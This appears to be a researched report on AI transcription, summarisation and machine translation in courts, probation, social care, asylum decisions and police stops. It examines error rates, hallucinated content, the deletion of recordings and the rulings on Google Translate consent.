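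Lawyers welcomed the study with conditions. Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wanted it to assess accuracy, fairness and confidentiality, and wanted courts to keep the audio so people could check the transcripts against it. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, asked how the ministry would protect recordings of hearings held in private. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, reports an academic's doubts about how AI would handle names, places and experts' technical language, and above all about hallucination.

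From spring 2027 victims will be able to get free transcripts of the judge's sentencing remarks. These are probably the easiest part of a trial to transcribe, because one practised speaker talks without interruption and often from a prepared text. Good results on them would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on cross-examination.

In September 2026 a Crown Court judge let six barristers record a case instead of taking notes by hand (Rose, 2026, *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*). The court acknowledged that this was "something of a leap into uncharted territory". Recording an English hearing without permission is contempt of court, so defence lawyers have rarely had a recording of their own to compare with the official transcript.

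### Justice Transcribe in probation

Justice Transcribe has been used most widely outside the courtroom, where it transcribes and summarises probation officers' recorded meetings with people under supervision. In October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of how the ministry chose, tested, introduced and evaluated the tool. The case study is meant as a practical example for other public bodies.

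The tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Staff said they spent less time on notes, kept better records and engaged better with the people they supervise. In earlier pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, the Ministry of Justice reported a 75% cut in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. None of these results measures how often a summary is wrong.

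The tool had summarised over 1.2 million meetings by 29 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), and over 1.5 million by 14 September. At that pace it would handle about 2.3 million a year, so the estimated saving is roughly 12 minutes a meeting. An officer who replayed a half-hour meeting to check the summary would spend more time than the tool saved, so the estimate makes sense only if officers check mostly from memory.

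Officers are also piloting a similar tool for pre-sentence reports, which judges read before deciding on a punishment. The tool drafts notes of the officer's interview with the defendant, which the officer corrects and uses as one source for the report. If the officer misses an error, it could reach the judge in the officer's own words.

### Kerala

A Kerala High Court memorandum of 27 September 2025 required every trial court in the state to record witness testimony with Adalat.AI, a speech recognition tool, from 1 November, according to Moneylife's *Kerala Becomes 1st State To Make AI-based Witness Recording Mandatory* (2025). Before that, judges wrote testimony down themselves, dictated it in open court or had a typist take it down, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*.

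The old method, handwriting, also had serious faults. In 2024 a man convicted of murder asked the High Court for legible copies of the depositions from his trial. The judge ruled that parties could have readable copies only where these already existed, and urged the court's administrators to consider newer technology, including AI (reported by Verdictum). For a defendant preparing an appeal, a typed transcript with some wrong words may well be more useful than illegible handwriting.

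The pilot began on 1 February 2025 in four courts in Ernakulam district, including a court for sexual violence against women and children, a civil court and a magistrate's court (Onmanorama, 2025). These courts hear a good range of cases, but the only result in the press is that the pilot "received positive feedback" (International Business Times India, *Kerala HC goes digital, AI set to transform court processes*). Reports of the order give no error rate for testimony in Malayalam, the state's main language, which has far less training material than English.

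On the day the order took effect, the High Court also published a glossary of 6,375 Malayalam legal terms, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC launches Malayalam legal glossary, voice-to-text platform to record witness statements* (2025). The glossary should make the wording of records more uniform, but it will not help with the names, places and everyday words that make up most testimony.

The Kerala High Court's guidelines on AI in the trial courts, quoted in BOOM's *Can AI Comprehend the Complexities of Indian Courtrooms*, acknowledge that most AI tools produce erroneous output. They make judges responsible for verifying the results. If Adalat.AI fails, a court can reportedly use another transcription platform that the High Court's IT staff have vetted.

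The most useful check on transcripts predates the software. India's code of criminal procedure requires the court to read completed testimony back to each witness, in the presence of the accused or the accused's lawyer, and correct it if necessary. If the witness disputes a passage and the judge does not agree to change it, the judge may record the objection instead. A witness who does not understand the language of the record is entitled to an interpretation. The judge then signs the record.

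Reading the transcript back to the witness catches errors while the witness still remembers the answer, and no lawyer has to replay the recording. It works less well on long testimony, since a tired witness may agree to a page with one wrong word. A witness may also miss "can" in place of "can't" when a clerk reads quickly.

When a judge repeats each answer into a microphone, the software transcribes one clear, familiar voice, but the record contains the judge's version of the answer. Recording the witness directly can keep the record closer to the witness's words, but with more errors for people who speak softly or in a strong dialect.

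### The Philippines

The Philippine Supreme Court turned to speech recognition because it had too few stenographers, Chief Justice Alexander Gesmundo said when the tests began (*Supreme Court starts AI pilot test*). The pilot ran from July 2023 to September 2024 in the Sandiganbayan, the country's anti-corruption court, and 41 lower courts, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SC cites successful pilot rollout of AI-powered transcription project*. The courts used Scriptix, a commercial product.

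Gesmundo gave the results in a speech to court stenographers in May 2025. Transcription took 50% less time on average, and up to 80% less in some courts. Manila Bulletin's *All courts set to use artificial intelligence-powered voice-to-text transcription* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 70% to as high as 95% with continued use, and that the software handled "Taglish", the mixture of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos speak.

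These figures are difficult to interpret. "As high as 95%" describes the best result, and the average may have been much lower. The reports do not say who checked the transcripts, how many words they checked or whether they counted added words as errors. The improvement might have come from changes to the software, better microphones or staff learning to use the system, and only the first two would necessarily carry over to a new court. The LaSallian's *Supreme Court eyes AI-assisted applications to optimize legal proceedings* (2025) gives a figure of 90%, from preliminary results, for a transcription tool trained on Filipino accents and dialects.

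If accuracy is measured by word error rate, 70% accuracy would mean 2,700 errors in an hour of testimony and 95% would mean 450. At 70%, typing from scratch becomes faster than correcting a draft, according to a 2016 finding cited by Simonotti and colleagues. Even 95% accuracy allows ten times as many errors as the English contracts do, so a stenographer still has many to correct.

When a witness switches between Tagalog and English in the middle of a sentence, the software may write a Tagalog word as an English word that sounds like it. The Philippine figures do not separate this mixed speech, called Taglish, from English, so they do not show how much difficulty it adds. They also do not cover the country's many other languages.

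Gesmundo has presented the software as help for stenographers. In the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Chief Justice Gesmundo Hails Court Stenographers as True Frontliners*, he said it could make their work "more efficient and more effective". Stenographers take notes during the hearing and prepare the transcript using tape recorders as an aid, according to the court's *Chief Justice Gesmundo Reassures Support for Court Stenographers*. Under the Philippine Rules of Court, a transcript certified by the official stenographer counts as correct until someone proves otherwise, much as in the United States.

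Stenographers who keep taking their own notes can check the draft against a record that the software did not influence. A court that uses the software to make up for a shortage of stenographers may lose that second record, and the certificate would then be based only on the draft and the recording.

Chambers and Partners' *Litigation 2025* reports that the court administrator told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 about a plan to use AI to translate testimony from local languages into English, but that no court was yet doing so. If the court combined this with speech recognition, the translation software would work from the speech recognition transcript, including its mistakes.

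### Testing, signatures and challenges

| Court | Published result | Who answers for the record | What a witness or party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Asylum Chamber, England and Wales | "Strong accuracy", no figure | The judge who uses the notes | Procedure promised in January 2026, details not announced |
| Crown Court, England and Wales | None yet from the AI study | Contracted transcribers, for current transcripts | Ask for a check against the court's recording |
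| Kerala trial courts | "Positive feedback" | The judge, who signs | The witness can object when the court reads the testimony back |
| Philippine pilot courts | 70%, rising to as high as 95% | The stenographer, who certifies | A party can try to prove the transcript wrong |

Of the three jurisdictions, Kerala gives witnesses the strongest right to object to the transcript but publishes the least about its software. In England and Wales and in the Philippines, a challenge usually comes later, from a lawyer who has to suspect an error before looking for it and needs a recording to prove it.

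Ireland has published a more useful test than any of these three jurisdictions. Its Courts Service tried a €170,000 system on recordings from courthouses around the country, partly because staff worried about strong accents and local expressions. People checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, which the service reported as a word error rate of 2.2%, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Poor sound caused more problems than regional accents.

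The numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%. The service may have averaged the rates of separate recordings, or counted some words differently. Either way, the result is far better than the Philippine figures, but the error rate is about four times what English contracts allow. Judges and staff in a small pilot will use the output to find passages in long recordings. The Courts Service does not treat it as a reliable transcript and tells them to check the wording against the audio. Outside companies will continue to make the transcripts.

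### The EU AI Act

As an EU member, Ireland must apply the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The Act puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case.

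The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place plain court transcription outside that point. The Commission's example is a system that transcribes hearings for the case file, separates the speakers, adds punctuation and corrects legal terms and names. The Commission accepts that errors in such a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it treats the system as a technical aid because the provider does not intend it to analyse or evaluate anything. Searching the transcript for where someone discussed a topic does not change this, so the Irish tool would probably not be high-risk either.

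The classification could change if AI then summarises the transcript, selects the key arguments or produces assessments that bear on the judge's decision. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting such a product into modules, because the Commission assesses linked parts together. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class. Point 8(a) does not cover tools that lawyers use for their clients.

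This line has a reasonable basis, since anyone with the recording can check a transcript sentence by sentence, while a summary may leave out the sentence that mattered. But the parties can check a transcript only if the court keeps the recording and lets them hear it, and the Commission attaches no such condition to its example. A missing "not" in a transcript that nobody compares with the audio can mislead a judge as badly as a poor summary. The Act does not bind the British courts, but by the Commission's reasoning a tool that produces structured case notes, such as Judicial Transcribe, would be closer to the high-risk class than one that only transcribes Crown Court hearings.

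How the Act treats translation is less clear. It exempts some systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal rules, give the translation of initial documents as an example. Translating testimony involves more choices, such as how to supply a missing pronoun. The Commission says a system that resolves ambiguities in legal sources is likely to be high-risk, but that statement concerns legal research. The Commission would probably treat a plain translation tool like a transcription tool.

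The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the start of the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by then may have longer. The final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A court that buys a tool in 2026 to summarise hearings could therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

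## Summaries of recorded interviews in social care and asylum cases

Social workers and asylum officials also use tools in which a language model condenses a transcript into a note, as Justice Transcribe does in probation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* explains that some tools format the note to fit the agency's forms. Staff often check and file only the note.

### Errors added by summarising

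A summary can be wrong even when the transcript is accurate. In a hypothetical example, a mother tells her social worker, "After Dad died I couldn't see the point of anything, but that was years ago." The software transcribes this correctly, but the language model summarizes it as "Mother cannot see the point of anything." The summary omits that she felt this way years ago, so a reader could mistake her past grief for a current risk.

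Word error rate cannot measure the accuracy of a summary, because a summary is not meant to match the interview word for word. A reviewer has to check whether the interview supports each statement in the summary and whether anything important is missing. The reviewer can check the statements by looking them up in the transcript, but finding omissions requires reading the whole transcript, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

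A summary can also mislead through emphasis. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it wrote and summarised case notes. More than half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, though not necessarily Gemma. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain mistake. Each summary may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

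### What social workers reported

Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that researches how AI affects society. In February 2026 it published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools in social work. Its researchers held 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that gives legal advice on social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar on children's care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The others were managers who buy or evaluate them and experts from industry and universities.

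Most interviewees said the tools saved time. Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Staff also said they listened better when they did not have to take notes, and some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the tools transformative. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker could see four times as many people a month.

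The benefits explain why councils adopted the tools so quickly. By Parker's count, 85 councils were using one product in 2025. At the webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said that his staff had been working nine unpaid hours a week and spending a third of their time on administration. He said that they saved up to nine hours a week on average in a pilot of a tool called Magic Notes. He has refused to use the saved time to increase caseloads. A manager elsewhere wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two, which would leave them less time to check the notes.

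The most serious error interviewees described was an invented mention of suicidal thoughts. The social worker involved said the client had "at no point" talked about suicide, and removed the passage before the note went into the council's system. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a campaign group's summary of the research, reports that such warnings appeared in official records, but the social worker's check kept this one out. Other tools produced gibberish or the wrong names. Some used formal, clinical language, and one social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific".

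One interviewee had seen a child's file with wrong names or a conversation about somebody's cat left in it, because a colleague had not proofread the note properly. No interviewee reported uncorrected errors in their own records, though several worried about their colleagues' records. Those who felt sure of their own checking may have been right, but they could not have reported errors they had missed.

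### Checking and responsibility

The tools require a social worker to approve each note. Some social workers checked the text line by line, sometimes for an hour or more, and a few of them saved no time. Others skimmed it for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and pasted it into the case system. A two-minute skim would probably catch an obvious error, such as an out-of-place mention of a cat in a child's file, but it is much less likely to catch a missing date in a sentence that otherwise matches what the social worker remembers.

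Councils also disagreed about where the tools were safe to use. Some banned them for assessments required by law, decisions about a person's mental capacity, and work to protect people from abuse. Others allowed or encouraged these uses if the person agreed to the recording and a social worker reviewed the result. The rules can also depend on who attends, since some police forces forbid AI recording in joint meetings about a child.

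Social workers accepted responsibility for the notes as part of their professional duty. Parker argues that they may be unable to assess the risks this leaves them with, because the faults come from models that other companies built. Bruff said it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. The social worker is the easiest person to blame. The institute wants regulators and councils to agree on accountability that extends beyond individual staff.

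The study found that some staff used AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans or rewrite key documents. The law firm Browne Jacobson saw this as a further problem because AI may then be shaping the details of decisions, when the tools are meant only to record evidence.

Interviews like these cannot give an error rate, because the interviewees described mistakes that they or their colleagues had noticed, and nobody counted the notes in which those mistakes occurred. The researchers also chose mainly people who used the tools, which probably left out some who had tried them and stopped. Councils could have supplied better figures, but most measured hours saved and few examined the quality of the records. Without a rate, it is unclear whether the tools invent mentions of suicidal thoughts in one note in ten, which would be a scandal, or in one in a million, which might be rarer than a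 tired social worker's own mistakes. Parker accepts that responsible use of the tools might produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's notes.

The human check matters to the public too. Jed Meers of the University of York told the same webinar about an experiment in which carers in England read descriptions of a care assessment. In one version a social worker took notes by hand, in another AI wrote a summary that a social worker checked, and in a third AI wrote the summary and no check was mentioned. Carers rated the third version much lower on nearly every measure of fairness. They rated the checked AI summary higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as an individual. They probably assumed that the check was more thorough than a two-minute skim.

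### A case note in the family court

The speaker in a family justice lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) said that court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, and gave social workers' transcription tools as one source.

Suppose the social worker had missed the invented mention of suicidal thoughts. A colleague who takes over the case reads it in the file and adds it to a list of concerns about the mother. The council later asks the family court for a care order, which would let it share parental responsibility for her child and decide where the child lives. The council's written evidence repeats the entry, and a psychiatrist who reads the papers before assessing the mother asks her about it. Three or four documents now mention suicidal thoughts, all because of the same invented sentence.

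The mother tells the judge that she never said what the note records. The council has the burden of proof, but a note made on the day normally looks more reliable than a parent's memory months later. The social worker can testify, but may remember only approving the note.

Some AI transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reports that Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE argued in September 2026 that, without the audio, the court cannot settle a dispute over what a parent said. She called this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards. Care cases in England and Wales are supposed to finish within 26 weeks of the council's application, so a recording made just before the application could be deleted about five months before the final hearing.

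Deleting the recording of an interview can also help a dishonest parent. A mother who did talk about suicide could say that the software invented the remark, knowing that no recording exists to disprove her claim. Lefley calls this the liar's dividend. Such false denials become more believable as the tools invent text more often, which harms honest social workers as well.

Before these tools arrived, social workers rarely recorded conversations, and courts managed with handwritten notes whose authors had chosen the words and could explain them under questioning. A social worker who approved a machine's sentence may have no idea where it came from. A similar problem has already arisen with a witness statement. *AI in the family courts*, by the family lawyer julia507, describes a 2026 case in which lawyers questioned a witness at length about using AI to prepare a statement, and the judge reportedly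 still could not tell how the witness had used it.

Some parents make their own recordings because they don't trust the social workers or want material for the case, according to Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court*. The Family Justice Council, which advises on the family courts, warns that covert recording can harm children and suggests that agencies offer to record openly.

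### Reasons to delete the recording

Data protection law tells organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. If a council records a conversation only to write a note, its reason for keeping the audio ends when the social worker approves the note. The recording also contains far more than the note, including a child's voice, remarks about neighbours and relatives, and things a social worker would leave out. Interviewees told the Ada researchers that recording already made some children uneasy, especially those who had been through police interviews. These children might say less if they knew the council would keep the audio for years.

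Every stored recording can also leak. *AI transcription tools*, Loughborough University's warning to its staff, lists security weaknesses, data transfers to other countries, and companies that train their models on uploaded audio. If a recording of a child describing abuse leaked, it would harm the child in ways a court could not undo.

Storage capacity is a weaker reason. An hour of compressed speech takes up roughly 15 megabytes, so a million hours would fit on a few large hard drives. Protecting the recordings, finding the right one and answering people's requests for copies would cost much more than the drives.

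Lefley accepts that the family courts need a rule that weighs these considerations, and JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to develop it together. She does not expect the companies that sell the tools to change them unprompted. She points out that police and prosecutors already stress, in their own procedure, the need to keep the original audio when AI transcribes it.

A council could also send the parent the note while the recording still exists. A parent who disputes a sentence within the 30 days could then ask the council to play the passage and keep the recording. This resembles Kerala's rule that a court reads testimony back to the witness. It would not help a parent who is too distressed to read the note, or a child whose words the note contains.

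### The Home Office trial

Asylum interviews differ because a full transcript is normally kept. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, tested software called Asylum Case Summarisation on existing interview transcripts. These can be 50 pages or longer, and many contain an interpreter's English version of the answers. The aim was to help officials refresh their memory of a case more quickly, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

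The trial ran in two offices, chosen because they were available, for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. In the first phase, 60 officials received summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 received summaries and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

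Technical specialists read every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled the cases with removed summaries in the usual way. The 23-minute figure therefore covers only summaries that passed this check, and it excludes the time the specialists spent checking.

The Home Office also found that sampled decisions made with the tool passed its quality review about as often as decisions made without it. The evaluation does not give the sample size, and none of the sampled decisions used the 9% of summaries that were faulty.

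The survey results are based on very few people. Only 26 of the 60 officials answered after the first phase, a response rate of 43%. After the second, 6 of 45 answered (13%), and the Home Office left them out. The percentages it published correspond to these numbers of people:

| Officials' answer after the first phase | Share | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
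| They would keep using the tool | 65% | 17 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the summary | 23% | 6 |

Some officials saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the trial simple. None of the 11 officials interviewed after the second phase thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence, as the priming experiments on the Bain call showed. The Home Office warned that the trial was small and relied on self-reporting, and recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout.

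### Since April 2026

The minister responsible, Norris (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that the tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. He added that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to make the decision. A bad summary should do little harm if officials read every transcript closely, but an official may read the transcript once and return to the summary later, when writing the decision. An omission would matter most then, because the official may have forgotten the details. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials have no duty to check the summary against the transcript.

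The error rate seems to have risen since the trial. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries after the rollout and 45 (22%) failed. If these were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between about 17% and 28%. The comparison with the trial is uncertain because the Home Office has not published the marking form, and its checkers may have applied a stricter standard than the specialists in the trial. Specialists checked every summary during the trial but only about 0.3% of those produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

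Illingworth points out that an applicant can correct the interview transcript but never sees the summary. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI, and Norris said the department had never given them details of its internal tools. A refused applicant might still find a false statement from the summary if it appears in the refusal letter. If the summary left out a beating that the applicant had described, the letter would probably not mention it, and the applicant might conclude that the official had read the account and thought it unimportant.

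Three barristers argued in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) that the software writes new text for the official to consider and may leave out crucial facts, whereas an index would only organise the transcript. They added that nobody outside the Home Office knows how it measured the 9%, or whether those summaries contained invented details or ordinary mistakes. They think that failing to tell applicants about the AI is probably unlawful. Open Rights Group, which commissioned the opinion, campaigns against the tools, and no court has ruled on the question.

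Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the Home Office has refused to disclose its instructions to the model and that nobody knows whether errors are more common for some nationalities or languages. In the trial, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said the numbers were too small to test every group. Norris told Parliament that officials had assessed the effects on equality and data protection before the trials, and that the department planned to publish an updated equality assessment once both its asylum tools were in use.

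The second tool searches and summarises the government's reports on conditions in other countries. The Law Platform reports on a 2026 appeal in which the judge concluded that the Home Office had refused a Moroccan woman's claim by citing a country report that had apparently never existed. He thought the references bore the hallmarks of AI, though he did not establish which software, if any, had written them. An outsider can check whether a published report exists much more easily than they can check the details of one person's interview.

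By late October, the inspector who oversees the Home Office's border and immigration work had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing the next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). An inspector with access to the files could compare a random sample of summaries with their transcripts and count the omissions by applicant's language. This is still possible for asylum cases because the Home Office kept the transcripts, but not for social work notes whose audio is gone.

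## Machine translation in police stops and asylum claims

In the asylum interviews that the Home Office summarises, an interpreter has often already translated the applicant's answers into English. Police officers and asylum seekers also use translation software when no interpreter is present. A mistranslated word can then determine whether a search was lawful or whether a judge believes an applicant.

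### United States v. Cruz-Zamora

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke Spanish and very little English. According to *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), an opinion of the US District Court for the District of Kansas, Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. Wolting then searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

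Police in the United States can search without a warrant if the person consents. The government has to prove that the consent was clear, specific and freely given, and that the person understood the request.

Trooper Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and had pointed to his eyes and then to the car. Google Translate turned the first version into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means "to look for", so the Spanish means "Can I look for the car?" Google Translate translated it back into English as "Can I find the car".

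Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in those words. Sara Gardner counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. When Wolting was probably asking about his driving licence, Cruz-Zamora replied "Do you have a driver for the license?", apparently repeating what he saw on the screen.

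Nobody could check the exact wording, because the trooper's camera had recorded the voices but not the typed questions or their translations. Shortly before the search, Cruz-Zamora had told Wolting that he did not understand. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." Judge Carlos Murguia could not tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to, or whether he thought he was obeying an order, and found that the government had not proved consent.

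Courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake, and prosecutors also argued that the mistake here was Google's. They added that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or destination. But he thought it unreasonable to rely on it for consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when the officer had better options. Wolting had agreed that a live interpreter would be more reliable, though he said he had not known one was available. The judge excluded the drugs from evidence.

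### Later rulings on consent

Other courts have disagreed about almost the same words. In an Illinois case, an officer used his iPhone to ask a driver named Leiva "Puedo buscar su coche?" Leiva said yes, and the officer found fake credit cards. Defence experts said the question meant "May I locate your car?" According to FindLaw, the trial court held that the translation was wrong but close enough.

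| Case | Request to the driver | Other evidence of understanding | Court's decision on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiva, Illinois | "Puedo buscar su coche?" | He answered yes | Valid |
| Salas Antuna, Texas, 2017 | First in English with gestures, then "Puedo buscar?" | He opened the boot of the car | The officer reasonably relied on the translation |
| Cruz-Zamora, Kansas, 2018 | Probably "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" | He repeatedly said he did not understand | Not proved |
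| Ramirez-Mendoza, Pennsylvania, 2021 | A statement that the officer would like to search, using *registrar* | No gesture or consent form | Not proved |
| Ceja-Torres, Kentucky, 2025 | Spanish text on a phone | He nodded, and had answered other questions in English | Valid |

The driver's behaviour explains these results better than the quality of the translation does. The translation used the wrong verb, *buscar*, in the first three cases, but only Cruz-Zamora had visibly struggled to understand.

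The Pennsylvania judge was the most critical of the software. *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, a legal blog post, reproduces much of the ruling. The app had used a doubtful word and turned the officer's question into a statement, which the judge considered more coercive. He called the app a useful tool "with an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and refused to assume that it had worked this time just because it usually does. He considered the gold standard to be an accurately translated consent form that the driver reads and signs. The officer also had a trained dog in his car but had not used it.

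The judge still upheld the search, because police may search a car without consent if they have good reason to believe it contains evidence of a crime. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that prosecutors could therefore use the package of fentanyl the officer had found.

The word *registrar* was probably a better choice than *buscar*. Spanish dictionaries give both "to search" and "to register" as meanings of *registrar*, but the government produced no evidence of this, and the judge would not guess. In the Kentucky case, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), the defence presented screenshots in which Google Translate had translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register", and argued that the same thing could have happened at the roadside. The federal appeal court called this speculation. The judges reasoned that a driver asked whether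 a trooper could "register" his car would have looked puzzled, and Ceja-Torres did not.

That ruling doesn't show that the app translated correctly. The appeal judges could overturn the trial court's findings only for clear error, and the trial court had believed the trooper. He said that he kept his questions simple and that, in his experience, Spanish speakers who misread a translation were obviously confused. But he could not have known about any who misread one without showing confusion.

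An officer could translate the Spanish back into English before showing it to the driver, as happened in the Kansas courtroom. This would have exposed the error with *buscar*. It could also wrongly flag *registrar*, and it will miss any mistake that the software reverses when translating back.

### An interpreter's words as evidence

In the consent cases, the software translated the officer's words. When an interpreter or a program translates a suspect's answers, the jury hears English words that the suspect didn't choose, and courts have had to decide whose statement the translation is.

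Federal Rule of Evidence 604 requires a court interpreter to be qualified and to swear to give a true translation. Minnesota requires police to find an interpreter as early as possible when they arrest someone who cannot fully understand the proceedings in English. That interpreter takes a similar oath. In *State v. Lopez-Ramos* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered whether someone who interpreted a police interview must testify at trial.

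Police questioned Cesar Lopez-Ramos about the sexual abuse of a 12-year-old girl. His first language was Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala, but they interviewed him in Spanish, his second language, through a commercial telephone interpreting service. The interpreter's English translation included the sentence "We had intercourse with her". Prosecutors played the recording to the jury but never established who the interpreter was or where they were working. Lopez-Ramos was convicted. He argued that the Sixth Amendment, which lets defendants confront the witnesses against them, gave him the right to cross-examine the interpreter.

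The majority disagreed, holding that an interpreter only conveys the speaker's words, as a court reporter does. The statement was therefore Lopez-Ramos's own, and he could not claim that his right to confront witnesses had been violated. A defendant can object that a translation is unreliable but has to prove that it was inadequate, which Lopez-Ramos had not tried to do.

Many courts that treat interpreters this way apply four tests from an earlier federal case. They ask who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how well qualified the interpreter was, and whether the speaker's later conduct fits the translation. The Minnesota majority found these tests helpful in some cases but did not rely on them.

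Three justices dissented. They compared the interpreter to a laboratory analyst, who must testify if prosecutors want to use the analyst's report. An analyst can mishandle a sample, and an interpreter can mishear or mistranslate a word. At the trial, the court's interpreter first translated one of Lopez-Ramos's answers as "I was drunk" and then corrected it to "I was under fear". The dissenters added that cross-examination is a right even when the evidence seems reliable.

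An appeal court in Maryland and the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama had taken the dissenters' view. According to Library of Defense, a reference work for Oregon defence lawyers, Oregon's Supreme Court reached a similar result through its hearsay rules in a case where a school tutor interpreted a child's report of abuse. Oregon prosecutors must justify admitting both the speaker's statement and the interpreter's.

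The disputed sentence in Lopez-Ramos's interview used "we", although the majority said he acted alone, and the dissenters marked the word as an apparent mistake. On cross-examination, the defense could have asked the interpreter about it. A second interpreter could also have checked the recording, since Spanish has different verb forms for "I had" (*tuve*) and "we had" (*tuvimos*). A recording that includes the original speech therefore protects a defendant whichever rule the court follows, provided that somebody listens to it.

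### When software interprets

The Minnesota majority remarked in passing that a machine could do the interpreter's job, and that nobody would then suggest the machine was a witness. If other courts agree, a machine translation might be easier to admit as evidence than a human one. The federal hearsay rules cover only statements by people, so even a court that insists on questioning a human interpreter might find no rule that excludes a machine translation.

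The four tests are poorly suited to software. The police supply it, as they supply most interpreters, and it has no motive to mislead. But its only qualifications are its results on other texts, and the Pennsylvania judge refused to rely on those for a single roadside question. The speaker's later conduct can help, although Cruz-Zamora stood quietly at the roadside, which he might have done whether he had agreed or thought he had no choice.

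When an officer relies on a translation program, nobody takes the interpreter's oath. The officer can testify to what he typed and what the driver did, but not to what the Spanish meant. The defence can call an expert, as Cruz-Zamora's lawyers did, but the expert needs the original input and output, which did not survive in his case. The defence can also run the same sentence through the program again, but the company may have changed the program since the stop.

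Draft Rule 707, which requires an expert, could apply more easily to a machine translation than to a transcript of clear speech, because translating takes expertise.

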